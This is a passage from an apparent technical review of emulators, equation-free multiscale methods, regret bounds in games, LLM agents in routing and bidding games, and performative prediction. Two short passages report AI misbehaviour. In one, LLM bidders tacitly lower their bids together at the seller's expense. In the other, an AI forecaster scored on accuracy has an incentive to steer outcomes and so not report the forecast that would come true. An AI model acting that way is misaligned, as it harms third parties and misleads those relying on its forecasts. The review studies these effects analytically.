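The whole project took 5,300 runs of about 30 seconds each, or about 44 hours of computing. Covasim's original calibration had taken more than 100,000 runs and nearly 35 days. When O'Gara and colleagues ran the model at settings chosen this way, with new random numbers, it reproduced the recorded diagnoses and deaths well, but active infections were harder to match.

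The comparison somewhat overstates the emulator's advantage, because the original team wanted thousands of individual runs that matched the data, while O'Gara and colleagues wanted settings that matched it on average. They also set the measurement error and the model's own error to zero, which raises every score. Some of the 99 per cent reduction therefore comes from assuming that Covasim is an accurate model of Seattle.

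Neural networks can also serve as emulators. Mondal, Anirudh and Selvaraj (2025), in *Multitask deep learning for the emulation and calibration*, trained one on 160,000 runs of a malaria model covering eight African sites. Its typical error was about 0.08 on outputs scaled from 0 to 1, and it ran several orders of magnitude faster than the model. But the training runs also take computing time, so an emulator like this saves time overall only if people use it a great deal. Mondal and colleagues found that 40 to 50 per cent of the runs would have been enough.

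In *ABM-UDE*, Murgai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) kept the standard equations for an epidemic and used a neural network only for the contact rate. Their surrogate produces a 90-day forecast in 20 to 35 seconds, which they describe as about 10,000 times faster than an agent-based model. They based this comparison on a figure of 100 processor-hours, which seems to come from a different model than the one they imitated. They tested the surrogate only on the scenario they had trained it on, so it is not yet clear how well it would forecast an epidemic under a new policy.

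### Bursts and leaps

An equation for the macro variables may exist even if nobody can write it down. Kevrekidis, Gear and colleagues, in *Equation-Free Multiscale Computation*, describe how to get the answers such an equation would give by running the agent-based model in short bursts:

1. Choose the macro variables and build a micro state that has the desired values. For an app with 30 per cent of the population, for instance, pick 30 per cent of the agents at random and make them users. Kevrekidis and colleagues call this "lifting".
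2. Run the model for a short time, so that any artificial details of the starting state can fade. They call this "healing".
3. Run it a little longer, measure the macro variables and estimate how fast they are changing.
4. Leap forward by assuming that they keep changing at that rate.
5. Build a new micro state with the new values and repeat.

If each burst lasts 20 steps and each leap covers 80, the computer simulates only 20 steps in every 100, which cuts the computation by a factor of five. In a population spread across space, it can also simulate only small patches and interpolate between them. If the patches cover a tenth of the area, the two methods together cut the computation by a factor of 50.

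This method can be accurate. For the app with an abandonment rate of 0.16, the result can be checked against the known mean-field equation. Suppose a week is 100 steps and 30 per cent of a large population uses the app at the start. A simulated burst of 20 steps raises the share to about 30.3 per cent. Extrapolating at the same rate over the remaining 80 steps gives 31.5 per cent at the end of the week, compared with 31.6 per cent from the equation.

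In a small population, chance reduces the saving. Among 10,000 people, random variation over a full week has a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The leap multiplies the random variation in the burst, so the estimate for the end of the week has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Averaging five separate bursts would reduce this to 0.3, but five bursts of 20 steps take as much computing as simulating the whole week. The method would then save time only if the bursts ran in parallel. Among a million people, the error from a single burst is only about 0.07 points, so one burst is enough and the method takes a fifth of the computing.

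Each leap magnifies any fast-changing details that the burst has not damped, so long leaps need a wide gap in speed between fast and slow processes. Karmakar and Dalal (2026), in *Generalised projective integration scheme in equation-free multiscale modelling*, point out that fixed burst and leap lengths become inadequate when this gap changes over time, and propose adjusting them during the simulation.

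### Finding tipping points

The same bursts can locate a tipping point without following the population to its final state. Suppose the share of people using the app rises by 0.69 percentage points a week in a burst that starts at 25 per cent, and by 0.54 in one that starts at 24 per cent. A straight line through these two results reaches zero growth at 20.4 per cent. New bursts near that value bring the estimate closer to the true tipping point of 20 per cent. An ordinary simulation would not settle there, because the share rises when it is above 20 per cent and falls when it is below.

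Repeating the search at higher abandonment rates also finds the app's other tipping point, at a rate of 0.25, where the lower and upper fixed points meet.

Fabiani, Evangelou and colleagues (2023), in *Tasks Makyth Models*, compared several ways of finding a tipping point in a model of 50,000 traders. Each trader's mood rises with good news, falls with bad news, and fades towards neutral between news items. A trader buys when their mood reaches +1 and sells when it reaches −1, and their mood then returns to neutral. Traders also react to other people's trades as news. If they imitate one another strongly enough, they all rush to buy.

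| Method | Strength of imitation at the tipping point |
|---|---|
| Simulating all the traders | About 45.5 |
| Equation derived by hand | 41.90 |
| Equation-free method | 45.60 |
| Two neural networks | 45.77 and 45.34 |

The equation derived by hand assumes infinitely many traders and approximates how often they trade, and its estimate is about 8 per cent too low. The neural networks did much better, but they needed training data from simulations at 41 strengths of imitation. One of them traced the unstable states inaccurately because simulations near those states blow up very quickly.

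*Enabling equation-free modeling via diffusion maps* (2021) points out that equation-free methods can also find equilibria that exist only at the macro level. For example, when a traffic jam travels round a ring road, every car keeps speeding up and slowing down, but the size of the jam can stay the same.

### When the macro variables are incomplete

Equation-free methods assume that the macro variables determine their own future. Suppose that people who delete the app never install it again. If 30 per cent of the population use it and nobody has ever left, 6.3 per cent join each week and 4.8 per cent leave, so the app grows. If 30 per cent use it and another 40 per cent have already left, 2.7 per cent join and 4.8 per cent leave, so the app shrinks. A forecaster who records only the share of users cannot tell these cases apart. Healing does not help, because former users do not disappear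 during a short burst of simulation. The forecaster has to add the number of former users as a second macro variable.

The arrangement of agents can matter in the same way. In the contact process on an infinite line with λ = 1.5, adopters form clusters and the behaviour eventually dies out. But if a forecaster builds the micro state by scattering a few adopters at random, they initially persuade others about three times as often as they give up. A burst too short for clusters to form would therefore predict rapid growth. For models of this kind, Kevrekidis and colleagues suggest including the frequency of neighbouring pairs among the macro variables. *Towards an efficient multiscale modeling of low-dimensional reactive systems* (2012) found that in chemical reactions on a line, both the choice of macro variables and how the other details were filled in could significantly change the prediction.

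*Multiscale analysis of re-entrant production lines* recommends checking whether the forecast depends on how one builds the micro state. If two micro states with the same macro values still behave differently after the burst, either the burst is too short or a variable is missing.

Even with the right variables, the macro variables change while the artificial details heal, so the burst may measure a different state from the one the forecaster wanted. Sieber, Marschler and Starke (2017), in *Convergence of equation-free methods in the case of finite time scale separation*, analyse a solution. It estimates where a macro state *x* will be after a time δ by finding a state *y* that gives the same result after the healing time as *x* gives after the healing time plus δ. Both runs then include the same distortion. Sieber and colleagues prove that the error shrinks to zero as the healing time grows,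 provided that the other details settle faster than the macro variables change. They acknowledge that practical applications rarely meet the theorem's ideal conditions. In models with randomness, a long healing time also amplifies the noise.

### Gaps in the data

Emulators go wrong when the outcome changes suddenly between the settings that researchers have run. Suppose they start the original app, which people can reinstall, with 90 per cent of the population, and its final share is 60 per cent at an abandonment rate of 0.24 and zero at 0.26. A smooth curve between these results would give about 30 per cent at 0.25, but from this start the app always either keeps at least half the population or loses everyone. More runs around 0.25 would reveal the jump, but the researchers need a reason to do them.

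Predictions outside the range of the data are even riskier. At rates of 0.16, 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22, the app keeps between 80 and 67 per cent of the population. A cubic curve through those four results predicts 53 per cent at a rate of 0.26, where the true share is zero. A Gaussian process would give wider error bars there, but the four runs contain no sign of a collapse. Mondal and colleagues found that their emulator was also less accurate at sites they had left out of its training.

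If the micro rule changes, researchers have to retrain the emulator. Surrogates of language-model agents have the same problem, and one wrongly predicted inaction in some group situations, according to *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026). An equation-free method adapts more easily because each burst uses the simulator's current rule.

### Is this still simulation?

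A trained emulator predicts the outcome at a new setting without a new simulation. This does not refute a claim of weak emergence, because the emulator generalises from earlier simulation runs, as Bedau's observers of 2-2 Life did.

A surrogate can also learn the micro rule itself. In *Learning Individual Behavior in Agent-Based Models with Graph Diffusion Networks*, Cozzi, Pangallo and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on ten steps of a predator-prey model and used it to forecast the next 25. In the best case, its average error in the population sizes was about 8 per cent. But the network still computes every agent's next state at every step, so this is a simulation with a learned rule.

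Equation-free methods are harder to classify because they apply the micro rule to every agent during the bursts but skip it during the leaps. They avoid simulation if that means computing every step, but not if it means running the micro rule at all. Bedau could reply that a leap is an extrapolation, not a derivation. This reply is good for exact trajectories, which the leaps do not preserve, but weaker for tipping points, where the error can be made arbitrarily small under the conditions of Sieber and colleagues' theorem.

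An all-or-nothing definition of weak emergence does not fit well when an outcome can be found with a fifth of the usual simulation. Hovda's degrees of emergence fit such cases better, but the degree would then depend on how much error is acceptable. For the app with 10,000 users and non-users, one burst of simulation a week gives a rough forecast with a fifth of the work, while matching the precision of a full simulation takes as much work as running one.

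## Guarantees from game theory

Game theory can put bounds on a collective outcome without running the micro rule or even knowing what it is. Emulators, by contrast, are trained on runs of an agent-based model, and equation-free methods run one in short bursts. Calculating the bounds requires only how well each agent does under every combination of choices, and a limit on how much better each agent could have done by making the same choice every time.

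### Two roads and six servers

In an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, thousands of people drive to work by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60*x* minutes, where *x* is the share of drivers who choose it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it and drives for 60 minutes. If half of them took the wide road, the other half would drive for 30 minutes, and the average would be 45.

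A game consists of players, the actions each can take, and each player's cost for every combination of actions. A combination is a Nash equilibrium if no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. If every driver takes the narrow road, that is an equilibrium, because a driver who switched to the wide road would still need 60 minutes. The price of anarchy is the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In this example, it is 60/45 = 4/3.

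That ratio is of little use if the population never reaches an equilibrium. In *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, Roughgarden (2015) extended many such bounds to any population whose members have low regret, meaning that none would have done much better by playing one fixed action throughout. If every player's average regret shrinks to zero, the frequencies of the combinations of actions they play approach a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a probability distribution over those combinations under which no player would gain, on average, by committing in advance to a single action.

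Low regret is a weak condition, as one of Roughgarden's examples shows. Four programs each pick one of six servers, numbered 0 to 5, and a program's load is the number of programs on its server, including itself. If all four pick different servers, each has a load of 1 and they are in a Nash equilibrium. Suppose instead that they use only the even servers in half of the rounds and only the odd ones in the other half. Two programs always share a server, the other two have one each, and all such arrangements occur equally often. Each program's load then averages 1.5. A program that stayed on server 0 would have a load of 1 in the odd rounds and 2 on average in the even ones, which also averages 1.5. No program has any regret, but play never settles down. A program that detected the pattern could keep its load at 1 by always moving to the next server along, which is empty, but regret compares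 its load only with what fixed actions would give.

### The bound

Roughgarden's bound relies on a condition called smoothness. Let *s* be any combination of actions, *s*\* the best one, and *C* the total cost. Imagine that each player in turn switches to their part of *s*\* while everyone else stays in *s*, and add up what the switching players would pay. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if this sum is never more than λ*C*(*s*\*) + μ*C*(*s*). The bound then takes three steps:

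1. By the definition of regret, each player's average cost is at most what they would have paid by always playing their part of *s*\*, plus their average regret.
2. Add this up over all players. Let *R* be the sum of their average regrets and *K* the average total cost per round. Smoothness holds in every round, so *K* ≤ λ*C*(*s*\*) + μ*K* + *R*.
3. If μ is below 1, rearranging gives *K* ≤ [λ*C*(*s*\*) + *R*]/(1 − μ).

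With no regret, the average cost is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ) times the optimum.

In a congestion game with linear costs, each road or server costs every user *ax* + *b*, where *x* is the number of users. Suppose a road has *z* drivers now and would have *y* in the best plan. A driver who switched to it alone would find at most *z* + 1 drivers there, including themselves, so the costs of *y* such switches, each considered separately, add up to at most *y*[*a*(*z* + 1) + *b*]. For whole numbers, *y*(*z* + 1) is at most (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*². The switches therefore cost at most 5/3 of the road's total cost in the best plan plus 1/3 of its current total cost. Summing over all roads gives λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, so the ratio is 2.5. Some of these games have equilibria that reach this ratio.

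Suppose ten agents have a total cost of 100 per round under the best arrangement, and each agent has an average regret of 2 per round. Then *R* is 20, and the average total cost is at most (5/3 × 100 + 20)/(2/3) = 250 + 30 = 280. Once the regrets are known, this calculation takes one line for any number of agents, so it is a shortcut in the strictest sense. The bound holds regardless of why the regrets are low.

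When there are so many drivers that one more makes no difference, *yz* replaces *y*(*z* + 1). Since (*y* − *z*/2)² cannot be negative, *yz* is at most *y*² + *z*²/4. This gives λ = 1, μ = 1/4 and a ratio of 4/3, so no network with linear travel times can have a higher ratio than Pigou's two roads.

Simple learning rules such as Hedge can guarantee low regret. Hedge chooses each action with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the losses that action would have caused so far. In *Learning in Games*, Foster, Li and colleagues (2016) derive how soon the bound takes effect. For example, if ten agents use Hedge to choose among four actions in a linear congestion game where an agent's cost per round is between 0 and 1, then by their formula the expected average total cost over 1,000 rounds is at most 2.70 times the optimum plus 0.45. A similar bound holds if new agents keep replacing old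 ones, as long as the turnover is not too fast.

### Paths that nobody can predict

The same kind of learning can follow a path that is practically or even logically impossible to predict. In replicator dynamics, the share *x*ᵢ of strategy *i* grows or shrinks according to how its payoff compares with the average:

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ × (payoff of *i* − average payoff).

The shares can describe a population or one learner's probabilities, and a matrix gives the payoff of each strategy against each other one. Average regret falls to zero in every game, in proportion to 1/*T* after a time *T*. Yet Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, built a game in which the shares follow the Lorenz attractor, the butterfly-shaped path that is the best-known picture of chaos. Their construction works roughly as follows:

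1. Shift the three variables in Lorenz's equations so that they stay positive. The growth rate of each is then a sum of terms such as *x*₂/*x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂/*x*₃.
2. Treat every such term as a variable of its own. Its growth rate is a weighted sum of the growth rates of *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, and therefore a weighted sum of the same terms. The equations now look like a model of competing species, in which each species' growth rate depends linearly on the numbers of the others.
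3. Divide every variable by the total, so that they add up to 1. A known theorem turns the species model into replicator dynamics, and the weights give the payoff matrix.

Under replicator dynamics, a game with only eleven strategies can reproduce the Lorenz attractor. Average regret quickly falls to zero, but the shares of the strategies keep circling the attractor's two lobes. With enough strategies, replicator dynamics can approximate almost any smooth system for any chosen length of time.

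A year later, in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), the same three researchers applied this method to a system of equations that other mathematicians had designed to simulate a universal Turing machine. The machine's input determines the starting shares, and the shares enter a certain region if and only if the machine halts with a certain output. As with Rule 110, the halting problem therefore rules out any general method for telling whether the shares will enter a given region.

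This theorem applies to specially built games and to learning in continuous time. The matrix may need as many as about 10¹⁷ strategies, although the researchers expect a smaller one would do. For Hedge, roughly the step-by-step version of replicator dynamics, they could prove only that it can imitate Turing machines for a limited number of steps. They also conclude that no general method can decide whether learning gets close to an equilibrium. This does not follow from their proof, because the regions in the proof represent a Turing machine's outputs rather than the area around an equilibrium, and a special case of an undecidable problem can be easy.

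The average can be bounded even when the path is unpredictable, because the proof of the bound doesn't use the order of events. Regret is a total over the whole period, and the smoothness condition holds for every combination of actions, so it doesn't matter which combinations occur or when. However, Andrade and colleagues' games need not be smooth with useful values of λ and μ, so regret is certain to stay low in them, but cost may not.

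In some games, a strong enough bound also makes the path of play easier to predict. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (2023) shows that if smoothness guarantees the full optimum, so that λ/(1 − μ) = 1, a family of no-regret rules can approach Nash equilibria.

### Do language models have low regret?

Language models were not designed to minimise regret, so whether they do has to be tested. In *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and several other models the losses that every action would have produced in all earlier rounds, then asked them to assign probabilities to their next action. The losses were random, drifted steadily or rose and fell in waves. The models also played one another in six standard types of game and 100 randomly generated ones. Average regret fell over time in most cases, and in most of the games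 it was often lower than that of standard no-regret algorithms.

The evidence that regret would eventually vanish is weaker. One of the two statistical tests checked only whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds, which would also happen if it were levelling off well above zero. The other estimated how fast total regret grew. Over 500 rounds of random costs, with the history condensed into totals, GPT-4o's regret grew roughly as *t*^0.85, so halving the average takes about 100 times as many rounds. For one of the standard algorithms, the exponent was 0.6, so halving it takes about six times as many.

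Park and colleagues also found two simple situations in which GPT-4 failed. In one, the good and bad actions swapped places every round, with some noise in the losses. An agent that prefers whichever action has done better so far can keep choosing the wrong one. In the other, an adversary used the model's probabilities to assign the loss to the action it favoured. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (Park and Ozdaglar, 2026) still describes regret minimisation as unsolved for current models. But the four studies it cites for this, including the one by Park and colleagues, date from 2024 and 2025, so they show little about the models of late 2026.

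Roughgarden's bound can still apply to agents that fail against an adversary, because it depends only on their regret in the game they actually play. Whoever runs the system can measure this regret from its records if they can work out how well the agents' other actions would have done.

That regret can depend heavily on how a developer presents the history to the agents. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior in Dynamic Routing*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes for 40 rounds. Two of the routes each had one congestible road, which cost each user 10 times the number of users, and another road that cost a flat 210. A third route used a free link to join the two congestible roads. This route was always the cheapest for an individual, because a congestible road never cost more than 180. But if all 18 agents took it, they would pay 360 each,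 whereas without the link they would split evenly between the other two routes and pay 300 each.

| What the agents saw, or who chose | Average number on the link route, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Full transcript with payoffs and everyone's choices | 4.7 |
| Summary with payoffs and everyone's choices | 10.9 |
| Full transcript with regrets and own choices only | 17.5 |
| Summary with regrets and own choices only | 17.7 |
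| Human subjects in an earlier experiment | 14.8 |
| Hedge | 13.9 |
| Nash equilibrium | 18 |

In this game, low regret determines the path of play as well as the average. The link route is always better than any other by at least 30, so each choice of another route adds at least 30 to total regret. If average regret is 3, at most 10 per cent of choices can be for other routes.

High regret is not necessarily bad for the group, though. If the number of agents on each route had stayed at its first-row average in every round, each agent's cost would have been about 298, almost exactly the optimum. Actual costs were higher because the numbers varied from round to round. The general bound is too loose to be useful here. It allows 2.5 times the optimum, or about 744 per agent, but the worst possible arrangement, with all 18 agents on one of the original routes, gives each a cost of only 390.

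In a version without the link, agents with full transcripts used the two routes equally often over the whole experiment, as in equilibrium. But in an average round, only about 15 per cent of the agents took the less crowded route.

### Agents that learn to predict one another

Agents might also end up with low regret by learning how the others behave. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions such agents eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Each agent starts with a finite list of strategies that the others might be following. In every round it updates the probability of each strategy by Bayes' rule, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and plays a best response to it. As evidence accumulates, nearly all the probability goes to the true strategy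 or to others that call for the same response, so the random draw rarely changes what the agent does.

The proof assumes that each agent's list of strategies includes the ones the others actually use, that agents can rule out the wrong ones by watching play, and that they carry out the plans they choose. The first assumption is hard to believe for models from different companies with different instructions. The proof also excludes some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, and gives no limit on how many rounds the learning takes. Kang argues that language models naturally reason roughly as these agents do. In Kang's experiments, copies of one small model, Qwen 3.5-27B, played each other. To apply the method, the software around the model supplied the list of strategies and found the best response by trying out candidates, so the results are better evidence for the method than for how models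 behave without it.

Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't guarantee the low regret that Roughgarden's bound requires. In a repeated game, agents in equilibrium may keep to an arrangement that is bad for them because they expect the others to punish anyone who leaves it. Regret is calculated without that punishment, as if the others would have acted the same way, so these agents can have high regret in every round. Kang's result for short-sighted agents, which consider only the next round, is more useful here. These agents end up close to a Nash equilibrium of the single round, and from then on their average regret is close to zero.

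### What the bound leaves out

The bound limits only the average total cost, so a few rounds could still be very bad, or one agent could bear nearly all the cost. If the average is at most 280 and costs are never negative, at most 28 per cent of rounds can cost more than 1,000.

Some games have no useful values of λ and μ. In one of Roughgarden's examples, the members of a network choose whom to link to, and everyone's cost is infinite if the network splits. Mixing the links of two connected networks can produce a disconnected one, so the switches in the smoothness condition can have infinite cost even though both totals on the other side are finite. A bound proved only for equilibria may fail for learners. When players choose one server each and costs are linear, the worst Nash equilibrium without randomisation has at most 4/3 of the optimal cost, but the four programs that alternate between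 odd and even servers incur 1.5 times the optimal cost with zero regret.

The optimum in the bound is also defined only by what is best for the players. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026), language-model agents bid for a resource, and each paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. With two agents that each value the whole resource at 2, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 at the Nash equilibrium. Agents told to consider only the current round moved to this equilibrium. When the prompt covered ten rounds and suggested low bids as a way to cooperate, the agents lowered their bids together.

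If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9, which is more than in equilibrium. Either could have earned about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35, so each has a regret of about 0.3 per round. The bidders still get half of the resource each, and it is worth 2 to them in total, as before. Their combined gain of 0.8 therefore comes entirely from the seller, who receives 0.2 instead of 1. Yao and colleagues count the lower bids as a move towards the social optimum because they add up only the bidders' profits. The seller is not a player in this game, so no bound on the players' costs would limit the seller's loss.

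## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Most methods described so far assume that the population never sees the forecast. But many forecasts are public, and people act on them. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and it fills up. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and puts it at the top of the page, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Social scientists call this reflexivity or performativity. Unlike irreducibility, chaos and chance, it can ruin a forecast that would have been exactly right if kept secret.

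### Morgenstern's argument and the reply

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reflexivity made economic forecasting impossible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarise his argument in *Performative Prediction*. When a forecaster with authority and a large audience publishes a forecast, businesses respond to it, and their responses change the outcome. Allowing for the response doesn't seem to help, because people will then respond to the revised forecast. Morgenstern compared this to Sherlock Holmes's flight from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off earlier. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes has to reconsider, and the reasoning never ends.

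In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, pointed out a gap in this argument. People's reaction to a forecast changes the outcome, but the new outcome may be exactly what the forecaster announced.

Suppose a candidate would get 48 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast. If a forecaster announces a share *p*, some voters join the side that seems to be doing well, and the candidate's share becomes 0.40 + 0.25*p*. A forecaster who announces 48 per cent gets the winner wrong, because the candidate then receives 52 per cent. A correct forecast must equal the share it produces, so *p* = 0.40 + 0.25*p*, which gives *p* = 0.40/0.75, or about 53.3 per cent.

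For the general proof, let *R*(*p*) be the outcome when the forecaster announces *p*, with both between 0 and 1. The outcome cannot be below the forecast at *p* = 0 or above it at *p* = 1, so if *R* is continuous, the two must be equal for at least one *p* from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods.

### When no forecast is correct

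If the reaction has a jump, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose the candidate's supporters become complacent when they expect to win. The candidate gets 45 per cent after any forecast of 50 per cent or more, and 55 per cent after any lower one. Every forecast below 50 per cent is then too low, and every other forecast is too high.

A game in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) could produce such a jump. Language-model agents decide whether to go to a bar. An agent that goes earns 10 if fewer than 70 per cent attend and loses 2 otherwise, while an agent that stays at home earns 1. If all the agents believed a published forecast of attendance, a figure below 70 per cent would send everyone to the bar, and a figure of 70 per cent or more would keep everyone at home. A correct forecast could exist if the agents differed in how much they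 trusted it. For example, if attendance fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero as the forecast rose from 60 to 80 per cent, a forecast of 66.7 per cent would come true.

A forecaster can also choose the announcement at random. In the election with complacent supporters, a forecaster who announces 50 per cent half the time and very slightly less the other half will be right on average, since the candidate's average share is also 50 per cent. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can learn such a rule by trial and error, however people react. After *n* trials, the average error is typically of order 1/√*n*. This answers Morgenstern only weakly, because each forecast in the example is still wrong by five percentage points.

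### Knowing the reaction and choosing the outcome

Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists, but finding it requires knowing *R*. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the first election reacted only half as strongly, the candidate's share would be 0.44 + 0.125*p*. Announcing 53.3 per cent would then produce a share of 50.7 per cent, and the correct forecast would be 50.3 per cent.

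Past data may be a poor guide to this reaction. The economist Robert Lucas made a similar argument about policy in 1976, now known as the Lucas critique. Suppose unemployment has usually been low when inflation was high. A government that raises inflation to create jobs may not succeed, because workers and firms will come to expect the inflation and raise wages and prices in advance. The old relationship held only while people had their old expectations. Similarly, a micro rule that researchers measured when nobody published forecasts may stop holding once somebody does.

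There can also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose 10 per cent of a bank's depositors will withdraw their money whatever happens, and the rest will do so only if they expect more than half of all depositors to withdraw. If depositors believe the forecaster, a forecast of 10 per cent will be correct, and so will a forecast of 100 per cent. The forecaster's choice then determines whether the bank survives, so the forecaster is steering the outcome more than predicting it. Such steering can be useful. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that companies used to coordinate their plans. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

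In Palacio-Vera's model, "trackers" do what they expect others to do, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy. Both revise their expectations after each error. When there are enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe it. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is that people may not believe the forecaster.

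Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even in otherwise well-behaved economies.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers usually assume that a model's predictions do not affect the data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption. Its data distribution, *D*(θ), depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

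There are then two ways for a model to be the best:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that this model produces.
- A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when each model is judged on the data that it produces itself.

Suppose the bank gives better rates to customers it trusts, so that when it predicts a customer will repay with probability *p*, the customer actually repays with probability 0.6 + 0.2*p*.

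| Bank's prediction | Actual probability of repaying | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 75% (stable) | 75% | 0.1875 |
| 83.3% (optimal) | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

The stable prediction is exactly right. The optimal one is too high, but it has a smaller average error because the better rates make repayment more certain and so easier to predict. A comment on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* describes the same incentive for an AI forecaster that earns points for accuracy. The forecaster can gain points by making the outcome more predictable, so it may not report the forecast that would come true.

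Companies deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data move when the parameters change, γ measures how sharply the error curve bends upwards around its minimum, and β measures how strongly a change in the data affects the curve's slope. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

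In the simplest case, a model predicts one number, θ, using squared error, and the prediction shifts the average outcome from μ to μ + εθ. Both γ and β are then 2, so the condition is ε < 1. Retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, and the stable prediction is μ/(1 − ε). This prediction is also optimal if the spread of outcomes does not change. The first election has μ = 0.40 and ε = 0.25, so each new forecast is a quarter as far from 53.3 per cent as the one before. In the bar example with gradual trust, attendance falls by five percentage points for each point added to the forecast, which is much too strong a reaction for the guarantee to apply. The table shows what happens if each forecaster always announces the previous result.

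| Announcement | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's share | 50.0% | 52.5% | 53.1% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Attendance at the bar | 68% | 60% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The bar's forecaster can still find the correct figure by making smaller adjustments. Moving the forecast only a tenth of the way towards the latest attendance would shrink the error by 60 per cent each time.

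### Limits of retraining

Such adjustments do not always work for models with many parameters. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that if εβ/γ can be even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, which theorists doubt any fast method can always do. The result holds even for squared error and data that shift in proportion to the parameters, but it concerns the worst case. A forecaster who needs only one number can find it by repeatedly halving the range.

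A stable model may also be a bad one. According to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), methods for finding stable models can converge to the model with the highest possible error. Perdomo's 2025 paper gives an example in which the probability of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50 per cent, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster who randomises around 50 per cent is right on average but learns nothing about whether the event will happen, and has an average squared error of about 0.25. Forecasting zero lowers the event's probability to 1 per cent and the average squared error to 0.01. Someone who checked only whether forecasts matched average outcomes would still prefer the forecaster who randomises.

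A company's users can mislead it about how everyone else will react to its predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from a sample, such as an app's existing users, and make predictions about a wider population. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicts while the population does the opposite. They prove limits on the resulting error and find that the more a model changes the world, the less it can learn from it.

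How much this matters depends on the forecaster's reach. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a firm's "performative power" as the largest average change it can cause in its participants' data by changing its algorithm. A traffic service with millions of drivers has more performative power than one with a few thousand. Morgenstern had already distinguished a single dominant forecast from several competing ones.

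### Evidence from polls and markets

Published polls may lead voters to join the leading side (a bandwagon effect) or the trailing one (an underdog effect). In a survey experiment with American citizens, Besco (2016) found that partisans were less likely to support a candidate who was well behind in the polls, especially if they often discussed their vote with others. But *Bandwagon Effects in British Elections, 1885-1910* reports that researchers still dispute which effect is normal, and suggests that the answer may vary between countries and types of election. If even the direction is in dispute, forecasters have no generally accepted number to replace the 0.25 in the example.

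One difficulty in measuring bandwagon effects is that people also expect their favourites to win. In *Expectations and Preferences in Presidential Nominating Campaigns*, Bartels used survey data from the 1980 American primaries and found that bandwagons were important, but also that people strongly projected their preferences onto their expectations. A simple correlation between the two would therefore exaggerate the bandwagon effect.

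Another difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) makes this point about prediction markets, where people bet on events such as elections. Donors and journalists see the market's odds, but they also see polls and debates, so the effect of the odds is hard to isolate. The same problem arises with unpublished forecasts. The economist W. L. Crum recalled suppressing a forecast of a sharp downturn at the Harvard Economic Service in the summer of 1929, partly because he feared that it would harm financial markets. Nobody can say what publishing it would have done. When an epidemic turns out smaller than forecast, the forecast may have frightened people into staying at home, or it may have been too high from the start.

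Researchers avoid this problem in experiments when they control what people see. In the follow-up to Music Lab, they showed participants false popularity figures, although these described past choices rather than forecasting future ones.

### Do AI agents react to forecasts about themselves?

No one seems to have run a controlled experiment giving a population of AI agents different forecasts of its own behaviour and measuring which ones come true. This should be feasible, since *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* points out that researchers can vary each part of what an agent sees while keeping the rest fixed.

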